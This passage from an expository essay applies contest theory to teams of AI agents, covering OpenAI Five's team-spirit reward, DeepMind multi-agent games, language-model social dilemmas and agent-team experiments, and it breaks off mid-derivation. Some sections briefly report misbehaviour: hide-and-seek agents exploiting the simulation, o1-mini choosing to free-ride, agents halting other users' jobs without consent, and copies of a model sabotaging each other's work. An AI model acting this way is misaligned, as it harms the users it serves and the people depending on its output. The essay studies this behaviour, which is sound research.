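South Korea's ministry could set the rules of its contest, but it could not decide how much the members of a consortium cared about one another. A developer who trains teams of AI agents against other teams decides both. The developer chooses who belongs to each team, what a win is worth and how much each agent's reward depends on its teammates' results. Researchers have to infer people's cohesion and spite from their behavior, but the developer sets both for these agents as numbers in a program.

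### How developers train teams against each other

Each agent runs on a neural network that turns what it observes into actions. At first the actions are close to random. After each stretch of play, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

In a two-sided game, the agent also needs an opponent, and it learns little from one that it always beats or that always beats it. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) attributes self-play's success in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to these games having only one equilibrium. Cooperative games can have several. Drivers, for example, can all keep left or all keep right. In such games, self-play often produces rigid agents that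 do badly with unfamiliar partners.

An agent that trains only against its newest copy can forget how to beat older strategies, so developers keep a pool of opponents. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) builds its pool by training the attackers while the defenders stay frozen. Once the attackers win and draw often enough, the program saves a copy of them to the pool, and the defenders start learning against opponents picked from it. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) instead trained many different agents at once and picked both teams from them. It also spread the best players' networks through the population, which kept opponents hard but beatable.

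The developer also has to decide how teammates share their reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a two-team zero-sum game as one in which teammates maximise a shared reward that is the inverse of the other team's, so if one team gets 1, the other gets −1. The contest model's assumption that spending does not change the size of the prize holds exactly in such a game.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

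Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI had trained for ten months, beat the world champions 2–0. Days later it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against members of the public.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), five copies of one network controlled a team's five heroes. The latest version of the network played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against an older version in the rest.

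A match involves some 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone would tell the network little about which of them were good. OpenAI therefore scored smaller events too. Every member of the winning team received 5 points. Other items went only to the hero concerned, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, a loss of up to 2 as its health ran down and a loss of 1 for dying. The program then turned these scores into the reward for each hero:

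reward = (1 − τ) · own score + τ · own team's average score − other team's average score

Here τ (tau) is a setting between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called team spirit. At 0 each hero keeps its own score, and at 1 all five receive the team's average. Subtracting the other team's average makes the ten heroes' rewards add up to zero.

The setting translates directly into cohesion and spite. With five heroes, the weight on a hero's own score is 1 − 4τ/5, because its own score is also a fifth of the average. The weight on each teammate's score is τ/5 and the weight on each opponent's is −1/5. Dividing by the weight on the hero's own score gives

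*a* = τ / (5 − 4τ) and *s* = 1 / (5 − 4τ)

For groups of five, the spending formula multiplies a selfish member's stake by 1 + 4*a* + 5*s*, which here equals 10/(5 − 4τ). The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each winner gains 100 and a selfish group spends 25.

| Team spirit τ | Cohesion *a* | Spite *s* | Multiplier | Each team spends | Share of the prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
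| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2 | 50 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 66 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 139 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 250 | 100% |

Even with no team spirit, spending is double the selfish level, because a hero that wins gains 5 and also avoids the 5 that the program would have subtracted if the other team had won.

Team spirit supplies the remaining factor of five by reducing the points a hero loses for its own setbacks. It doesn't make victory worth more, since every hero already receives the full 5 points for a win. At τ = 0, a hero that dies loses 1 point, while at τ = 1 the hero and its four teammates each lose 0.2. Full team spirit therefore spreads the losses from effort as widely as the gain.

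Spite rises with cohesion because the weight on the hero's own score falls while the weight on each opponent stays at one fifth. A developer who wanted loyal agents without spite could leave out the subtraction of opponents' scores. The multiplier would then be 5/(5 − 4τ), which rises from 1 to 5 as τ goes from 0 to 1.

The subtraction also removes any reason for restraint. If fighting less saved every hero on both teams a point, each hero's own score and the other team's average would both rise by 1, so nobody's reward would change. Two evenly matched teams always have an expected reward of zero, so the earlier prisoner's dilemma has no counterpart here.

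OpenAI started with low team spirit because the algorithm has trouble telling which of an agent's own actions helped when the agent receives a share of the reward for everything its teammates do. The contest model leaves this problem out. During the ten months, OpenAI raised the setting from 0.3 to 1. In a second run, Rerun, it began raising the setting from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. OpenAI had planned to go on to 1, but Rerun passed the first system's level before then and went on to beat that system's final version in over 98 per cent of games.

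Smaller tests of early training had similar results. Agents with no team spirit improved fastest at the start, but those at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected a team spirit of 1 to be best later in training but had not tested this. They also tried picking one of four settings at random for each game and letting the agents observe which it was, hoping that very selfless and very selfish games would produce new styles of play. They soon dropped the idea because it did not help.

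All these tests measured skill, but the figures in the table concern effort. A more direct test would be to train teams at several settings of team spirit and compare how much health and how many lives their heroes gave up in evenly matched games.

### What teamwork emerged

In Dota 2, the developers decided how much each agent's reward depended on its team. In two projects at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, agents' rewards changed during training according to what won matches, so these projects come closer to testing whether rivalry produces cohesion.

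In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulation. Each match drew four agents at random. Each agent received rewards for scoring, penalties for conceding, and small rewards for running towards the ball and moving it towards the goal. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47 per cent could inherit the stronger agent's network and a slightly altered version of its reward weights.

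Over time the weight on running towards the ball fell quickly and the weight on match results grew. Early on, both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as long interceptions. In a separate test, one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front and a teammate waited on the left or the right. After 5 billion training steps, agents completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 on the other. After 80 billion steps they completed 76 and 56.

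The agents' rewards moved from personal goals to team goals because the teams that made this shift won more. Competition thus produced a form of cohesion, although selection acted on winning, not on concern for teammates. Liu and colleagues did not compare these agents with teams trying to reach a fixed score. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, people contributed as much to reach a target that harmed no one as to beat a rival, and the football agents might do the same.

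Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents on capture the flag, in which teams score by carrying the other side's flag back to their own base. They drew the teammates and opponents for each match from this population, choosing agents of similar skill. Each agent had an internal reward with its own weights on 13 kinds of game event, but the process that copied and altered the better agents depended only on who won.

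After 450,000 games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of strong human players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair and still won only a quarter of their games. The agents also worked with partners they had never met, including people.

During training, the weight on tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base, doubled, and so did the penalty when opponents captured a flag. These changes could reflect growing spite or a stronger motive to help one's own team. As in Konrad and Morath's theory, selection for winning cannot distinguish the two motives, because each game has one winner and an agent that hinders the other team helps its own by the same amount.

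Partway through training, agents learned to help by following a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later mostly stopped doing this. Towards the end they defended their own base more.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, which used a simple team reward. Each hider received 1 point if every hider was out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, while seekers received the opposite. Teams of one to three members shared a yard with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place.

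After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, hiders had learned to lock the ramps far away. By 380 million, seekers were standing on boxes and riding them to the shelter, and hiders responded by locking every box first.

Under these rules the seekers succeed if any one of them sees any hider. The hiders' contest therefore resembles the weakest-member case, like the security of model weights, and the seekers' contest resembles the best-member case. Baker and colleagues measured the division of labour by counting the boxes that hiders locked during the preparation time. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more than a single hider, and teams of three 36 per cent more. The average hider therefore locked 63 per cent as many boxes in a team of two as alone, and 45 per cent as many in a team of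 three. In a human team that might be free-riding, but a hider gains nothing by resting, because it loses no points for moving. The limited number of boxes is a likelier cause.

### Where the model breaks down

The largest gap between these games and the contest model is that hiders can move without penalty. When effort carries no penalty, even a selfish agent does all it can in the time available. Cohesion then cannot raise effort, as in the earlier example with a cap on spending, and better teamwork only improves how agents use the same time.

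Effort in Dota 2 does have a cost, but an inconsistent one. Heroes lose points for injuries and deaths. When they spend gold, however, they keep the points they earned for collecting it, and they gain a few more for buying equipment. The penalties also shrink during the match. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that falls by 40 per cent every ten minutes, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their points late in the game. A hero that dies in the 45th minute therefore loses about a tenth of the points it would have lost at the start, while a win is still worth 5. In the model, a falling cost of effort leads to more effort, so the heroes have good reason to take greater risks as the match nears its end.

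A hero can also pursue its own interests by collecting gold far from its teammates. As with Münster's players, this takes time away from the fight, and higher team spirit gives a hero less reason to collect gold when the team needs help. The heroes' rewards don't account for the cost of computing. OpenAI paid that cost for both teams and kept the skills the heroes learned by fighting, much as South Korea's ministry benefits from the efforts of the consortia that lose.

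Agents that share a reward have no motive to free-ride, but some can still end up idle without choosing to leave the work to others. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier observation that when one agent learns to play reasonably well before its teammate, the teammate may stop experimenting because its mistakes would get in the way.

Unlike human contestants, these agents cannot give up. People abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI Five won against the public, some right after hero selection, while OpenAI Five never abandoned a game. The hiders did find a way out by running off the playing area behind boxes, which Baker and colleagues listed among the unwanted ways agents exploited the simulation. Any agent that strayed too far lost 10 points, ten times as much as it could lose at any moment by being seen. A country or company that expects to lose, by contrast, can cut its spending.

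Agents in a zero-sum game cannot usefully make peace either, because a deal that helps one team hurts the other. Where a deal would benefit both sides, agents may not find it through learning alone. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* that agents learning separately in simple models of economic competition failed to discover beneficial alliances. The agents found these alliances once the researchers let them sign binding contracts.

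The contest success function fits poorly if spending is measured in computing power. The first system used about 770 units of computation by the time it beat the world champions, and Rerun used about 150. Under the Tullock lottery form, Rerun would win about one game in six. It won over 98 per cent because it started with the final version of the rules and the design. OpenAI had spent ten months working these out while training the first system, and that spending reduced the computation Rerun needed.

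Group membership is clear within each match but changes between matches. In capture the flag and football, an agent's teammate in one match may be its opponent in the next. In Dota 2 and hide-and-seek, one network usually plays both sides. Such an agent has no lasting group to be loyal to, and any hostility it learns is tied to the label that marks players as opponents.

### Teams that share rewards without fighting

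To isolate the effect of sharing a reward, researchers must remove the rival. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into teams that did not compete. In each round, an agent met a partner and learned which team the partner belonged to. It could either cooperate, losing 1 and giving the partner a benefit of *b*, or refuse. Each agent received its team's average reward.

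With five teams of six, an agent's partner was a teammate one time in five. Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent deciding before it learned its partner's team would gain from cooperating only if the chance of meeting a teammate was at least 2/(*b* + 1). That threshold is two thirds when *b* is 2 and one third when *b* is 5, so the agents should have refused in both cases. Instead, they cooperated with teammates almost from the start. They refused outsiders when *b* was 2 but cooperated with them when *b* was 5, even though refusing an outsider always gives a higher payoff.

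These teams had strong cohesion and no built-in spite, and their goodwill extended to outsiders once the gains were large enough. When *b* was 5 or 10, agents earned about as much under every division into teams as they did in a single team of all 30. Agents without teams earned less.

The second test was a game called Cleanup, in which six agents pick apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six separate agents or a single team of six sharing one reward. Radke and colleagues found that agents in the smaller teams took on more efficient roles.

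Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used Cleanup and a game in which apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. They drew groups of five from a population of 50 agents. Each agent had one network that chose its actions and another that added an internal reward based on how all five players were doing. Evolution copied the action networks of agents that scored well individually. The five members of a group shared a reward network, and evolution copied it if the group's total score was high.

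This arrangement solved both dilemmas without anyone writing a rule in favour of sharing. In Konrad and Morath's theory, selection between individuals yields very little cohesion, and Wang and colleagues cite theory that it does not produce altruism when individuals meet at random. The groups in Wang and colleagues' study compete only to have their reward networks copied by evolution, and no group takes apples from another. Selection between groups can therefore produce cooperation without any conflict spending.

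One simulation found the opposite link, with hostility strengthening loyalty. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, built two groups of agents that search for food and have needs such as safety and belonging. When they added a bias against the other group, the agents attacked outsiders and their own groups became more cohesive, although some agents from hostile groups became close friends. But they wrote the agents' behaviour by hand, including the rule that helping others satisfies the need to belong. The simulation therefore works out the consequences of a theory of human motives and is not evidence of what training would produce.

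### Self-play with language models

Self-play with language models usually has one player on each side, so no player has teammates to free-ride on or care about. *Search Self-play* (2025) reviews methods in which a model sets problems and a model solves them, and some of these methods train both roles. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a single model plays both the challenger and the solver.

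Other recent work trains language models on games in which both sides can gain. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cooperation brings no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. It looks for a strategy that cooperates, gives others a reason to do the same, and stops cooperating when a partner exploits it.

According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), training against a varied set of other players is enough to produce cooperation in such games. The agents learn to infer during play what kind of player they are facing and to respond in the way that gives them the best result. Because an agent adapts like this, the other player can pressure it by making a good result depend on its cooperation. When both apply this pressure, both end up cooperating.

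OpenAI Five also trained against a varied pool of opponents, which made it harder to beat. Such training teaches agents to win when only one side can, but it can teach them to cooperate when the payoffs let both sides gain.

### Does learned rivalry carry over?

A team that has learned to fight might keep fighting after the rules change. OpenAI Five could not be tested for this, because its network accepts only the inputs and actions of Dota 2. Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks, comparing them with untrained agents and with agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: remembering a place, locking boxes in order and building from a plan. But each agent worked alone, so the tests measured skills and gave no opportunity for hostility.

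Language models can read the rules of a new game, so the question is more pressing for them. There is evidence that cooperation learned in one game can carry over to another. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters to cooperate in one game, then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a game where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. The trained copies were told to exploit others but completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for 100 untrained copies that were also told to exploit others.

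Training in one game therefore changed conduct in another, even against instructions. The study also tracked how far each population leaned towards cooperation. Both started at −0.8, and the trained copies moved by 0.046 and the untrained ones by 0.002. These shifts are very small next to the fourfold difference in completed trades, so measuring agents' professed attitudes could miss most of a change in their behaviour.

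If cooperation can carry over, rivalry may too, though not necessarily in the same way. Developers usually train language models to be helpful, so training them to cooperate builds on existing habits, while training them to be hostile works against those habits.

An experiment to test this could start with three copies of one model. The first would train in teams against other teams, with rewards that add up to zero. The second would play a version of the same game in which teams are rewarded for beating a fixed score, as in the studies by Jordan and colleagues. The third would receive no further training. The second copy is needed to separate the effects of rivalry from those of working in a team.

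All three would then play the two-pool game of Halevy and colleagues, in which only one of the pools takes money from the other team. If rivalry carries over, the first copy should put more into the harmful pool than the second. Böhm and colleagues' money-dividing tasks would give separate estimates of *a* and *s*. The researchers could check whether these match the weights in the training reward, since the agent may not have learned what the developer rewarded.

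An agent may also do badly in a new game because it does not understand the game, and retraining helps to tell this confusion from hostility. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts with agents trained to be selfish and gradually increases the share of reward they exchange with each other until they switch to cooperating. The same method could show whether agents trained on rivalry need a larger share of the other team's reward than the second copy does before they cooperate, or only need more practice. The choice of game matters, because exchanging rewards did not improve the group's results in one of the study's environments.

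A final variation would change how the instructions describe the other players. If the first copy chose the harmful pool only when the instructions described the other side as an opponent, it would have learned a role, and a developer could avoid the problem by changing the description. If it also took money from players described as partners, the developer would have to train the hostility out.

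## Do teams of language-model agents behave like groups in a contest?

Developers usually build a team of language-model agents without training it against a rival. They take a ready-made model, start several copies and describe each copy's role, teammates and opponents in written instructions. Any cohesion comes from the model's general training or from these instructions, not from a reward formula like the one OpenAI used for its Dota 2 heroes, which included a "team spirit" setting.

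### A tournament with rival teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether rivalry between teams makes language-model agents more cooperative. They started from a theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups together reliably sustain human cooperation, though neither does so alone.

Six copies of one model played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The instructions gave the two actions neutral names. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. A lone defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. A match could last several rounds, and either player could leave early. There were three versions of the tournament:

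- Repeated interaction: there were no teams. Everyone played everyone else, in 15 matches, and the instructions told each agent to aim for the highest personal score.
- Group competition: two teams of three met in nine matches, all between members of different teams. Agents aimed for the highest group score.
- Combined: there were again two teams of three, but teammates also played each other, which made 15 matches. Agents aimed for the highest group score and the highest personal score.

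Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three small open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices. The figures in brackets are for the first round of a match, when agents did not know whom they were facing.

| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22 (27) | 23 (26) | 32 (39) |
| Phi4 | 21 (29) | 13 (29) | 43 (43) |
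| Cogito | 50 (61) | 59 (71) | 55 (65) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. The gap between cooperation with teammates and with rivals was widest for Phi4 and narrowest for Cogito. Six of the 15 combined matches were between teammates. If matches were equally long and agents cooperated with rivals as often as in the group-competition version, Phi4 would have cooperated with teammates roughly 88 per cent of the time and Qwen3 roughly 45 per cent. Cogito did worst on questions testing whether the models understood the game, so its high cooperation rates may reflect habit rather than strategy.

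These results do not show that rivalry created the loyalty. The group-competition version had no matches between teammates, so its average could not reflect loyalty. In the combined version, the agents may simply have followed their instructions, which asked for a high group score. Two teammates add 6 points to that score if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. In the notation of the contest model, an agent whose *a* is above two thirds gains by cooperating with a teammate whatever the teammate does. A version with teams but no rival would have helped to show whether rivalry mattered, since Jordan and colleagues found that people gave as much to reach a harmless target as to beat another group.

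Tonini and Galke emphasize the first-round figures because agents cooperated more even with opponents they could not identify. But an unknown opponent was a teammate two times in five in the combined version and always a rival in the group-competition version, so an agent that worked this out had a reason to cooperate more in the first round of the combined version.

The tournament also doesn't measure conflict spending. Agents spend nothing to defect, and a team cannot give up resources to improve its chance of winning. The nearest equivalent is the points rivals lose when both defect, since they get 2 points between them instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. Tonini and Galke left scores out of their analysis because agents that quit matches early had played different numbers of rounds.

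### An AI race between single players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a game in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

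A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a cap of 60 per cent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only 27 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins outright and expects 103. As in an all-pay auction, whoever is slightly ahead gets the whole prize, so each player is tempted to take a small risk and both can end up taking large ones.

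People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected fewer Unsafe choices under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, unplanned analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people less likely to choose Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each person's first move.

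In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17 per cent of the time), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent), Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 per cent). Google's three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

Individual models varied much less than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while every Opus 5 race they sorted fell into just two, both of which began with each side choosing Safe. The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of people and Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

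Instructions could reverse how a model reacted to its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the current state of a race 37 per cent of the time and an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. A model may therefore make sensible-looking moves without correctly tracking the state of the race, although larger models probably do better.

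Nobody in these races has a teammate, so the races can't show free-riding or cohesion. Choosing Unsafe also differs from ordinary conflict spending, because it brings a higher immediate payoff and only the winner risks a loss. The races do provide evidence on how one side responds to another. In the contest model, a selfish group cuts its spending when a more cohesive rival pulls far ahead. Many people in the races instead answered an Unsafe move with one of their own, and if teams do the same, one side's escalation will spread to the other more often than the model predicts.

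Each model's narrow range of play also matters for teams made of copies. In the contest model, one member of a selfish group can make all the effort while the others make none, but copies with the same instructions tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could talk to each other, and all of them settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

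### Leaving it to a teammate

The best evidence that agents in a team leave necessary work undone comes from teams with no rival. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose data on which no program could do both, so they could see which goal the agents favoured in each run.

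In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the others. Across the two tasks, a model's general ability did not predict how much safety its teams would lose.

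Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records and check whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

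The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The result looks like free-riding, and the task resembles the best-member case, since one agent that tested the whole program could have protected everyone. But free-riders spare themselves effort or expense, and these agents lost nothing by working. They mostly kept to the module the manager had given them, which is often what a developer wants.

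The remedy also differed from the one in the contest model, where members stop free-riding when they care more about each other's payoffs. These agents already had a common goal, and asking them to review each other's work didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, raised the safety score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

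Some language models free-ride when contributing would lower their own earnings. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could keep their tokens or put them into a project that benefited the whole group. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 10 tokens in the first round. By the second, its reasoning was that nobody could punish it for giving nothing and that free-riding would earn it the most.

### When every agent serves someone else

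Agents may also share a workplace without sharing a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted a queue of jobs done overnight, but their shared budget of tokens, the units of text that models process, was too small for all the jobs. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.

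With Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent, and separate agents that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. Separate agents also did worse in the other three settings (a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes and group bookings), although the size of the gap depended on the model.

As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 (from about three agents to two) and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol (from about three agents to four). This resembles Katz and colleagues' result that a larger group makes no more effort in total, but the cause must be different, because an agent that does nothing in this setting gets nothing for its user and so is not free-riding.

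The setting is closer to the contest in which every contender fights all the others. When agents start more jobs than their budget lets them finish, the tokens spent on unfinished jobs are wasted, which is a form of dissipation. Paliskara and colleagues found that the low scores of larger teams were most strongly associated with spending on unfinished work.

Some agents also interfered directly by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so these hostile acts sometimes moved tokens to more valuable work. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

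As in the software teams, putting one agent in charge helped. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's work by value. Claude teams with this lead did better than the single agent when there were 4 or 8 users, but not 16.

Conflict was much more open in an experiment by Anthropic. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. This comes close to conflict spending, because the agents spent their time fighting over control of the program instead of improving it.

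With older models such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In some of these truces, the agents agreed to compare how fast the three versions ran, and the agents with the slower versions gave way. No one had told the agents to be hostile, so incompatible goals were enough to start a fight. But each side had only one member, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loyal team would fight longer.

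### Language models in contest games

The most direct evidence would come from language models playing the contests that economists study. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Researchers have simulated all-pay auctions with language models, but as a supplement to work on ordinary auctions.

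A related experiment used the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had more than 200 people each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. When the researchers added strategies from popular language models, people still took the top ten places. Unused trips had no value, so the game shows how well players divide a budget, not how much of it they would give up to win.

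*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) covers more than 1,000 ordinary auctions with five models. The models' bids differed in size from people's, so they are a poor guide to how much people bid. However, three of the models did worse in many of the same kinds of auction that people find harder.

Two sources suggest quite different results for a Tullock contest. Teo argues that models reproduce the textbook solution to well-known games because it appears in their training text. If so, selfish teams in the running example would spend 25 each. People would probably spend more, as they usually do in such experiments. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in two competitive games tended to cooperate instead of settling at the equilibrium when the instructions covered several rounds and both sides could gain. Agents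 that did this in a contest would spend less than 25.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has two rival teams whose members have a reason to keep their budgets. A suitable experiment could have two teams of five agents. Each agent would get 100 credits and choose how many to put into its team's pool. A Tullock lottery would pick the winning team, and each member of that team would receive another 100 credits.

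Unspent credits must be worth something, or agents will spend them all, just as the hiders in OpenAI's game moved freely because moving carried no penalty. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this. Its agents spend energy on every token they generate, earn it by answering questions and shut down when it runs out. A model of size 9 spends one and a half times as much energy per token as a model of size 4. Agents told to maximise the group's total energy gave some away to restart others, and occasionally shut down as a result. Agents rarely sabotaged others, even in the version that let them do so for little energy.

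Researchers could vary cohesion by paying each agent a share, *a*, of its teammates' net earnings. The contest model predicts that each team will spend 25, 50 and 125 credits when *a* is 0, 0.25 and 1, respectively. Even fully cohesive agents would each contribute only 25 of their 100 credits, so the budget would not limit their spending.

That would test whether cohesion raises spending, but not whether rivalry creates cohesion. To test whether it does, researchers should keep the payoffs selfish and measure *a* and *s* before and after agents learn of the rival. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which 64 agents in two groups each choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. For comparison, some teams should play for the same prize against a fixed target.

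*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that when copies of one model fill every place, an agent that follows a fixed rule can look like one that weighs the stakes. Some teams should therefore face a scripted rival whose spending the researchers choose and announce. The best replies then differ sharply:

| Rival spends | Best reply of a selfish team | Best reply of a fully cohesive team |
|---|---|---|
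| 25 | 25 | 87 |
| 125 | 0 | 125 |
| 250 | 0 | 104 |

A team that spends the same amount in every condition is following a habit. The instructions should not suggest a fair share for each agent, because agents may repeat it. Researchers should also test whether the agents can calculate their chances of winning. They should count each contest as one observation, since five copies of a model do not make five independent decisions.

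The experiment should also include a single agent that manages all five members' credits and tries to maximise their total. The model predicts it will spend 125, the same as five fully cohesive agents. If the five agents spend much less than the single agent, diffusion of responsibility is a more likely explanation than a lack of cohesion. The researchers could then put one member in charge of winning. If spending rose while the measured *a* stayed the same, that would suggest leadership can make teams of agents spend more without making them more cohesive.

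## What if competition makes the prize larger?

Almost all the contests so far had a prize of fixed size. But AI research creates value, and two laboratories competing to build the better model may both produce good ones. Some critics add that an AI race has no finish line, so no one can win it. The formula can account for the first objection directly, and its results help in judging the second.

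### A prize that grows with spending

Suppose each member of the winning group gains v + bX, where X is the two groups' total spending and b is the amount each unit of spending adds to each winner's gain. If v is 100, b is 0.1 and the groups spend 50 between them, each of five winners gets 105 instead of 100, so the spending adds 25 to the whole prize.

Group A's chance of winning is still its share of total spending, so each of its members can expect to gain

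(X_A / X) · (v + bX) = v · X_A / X + b · X_A

The first term is the contest with a fixed prize. In the second term, total spending cancels out, so each unit that A spends brings each of its members an average of b, whatever B does. A selfish member keeps spending until the gain from one more unit equals its cost of 1:

v · X_B / X² + b = 1

Both groups spend the same amount, so X_B is half of X, and total spending is

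X = v / (2(1 − b))

A member of a fully cohesive group counts the gains of all n members, which multiplies the left-hand side of the condition by n. Total spending then becomes

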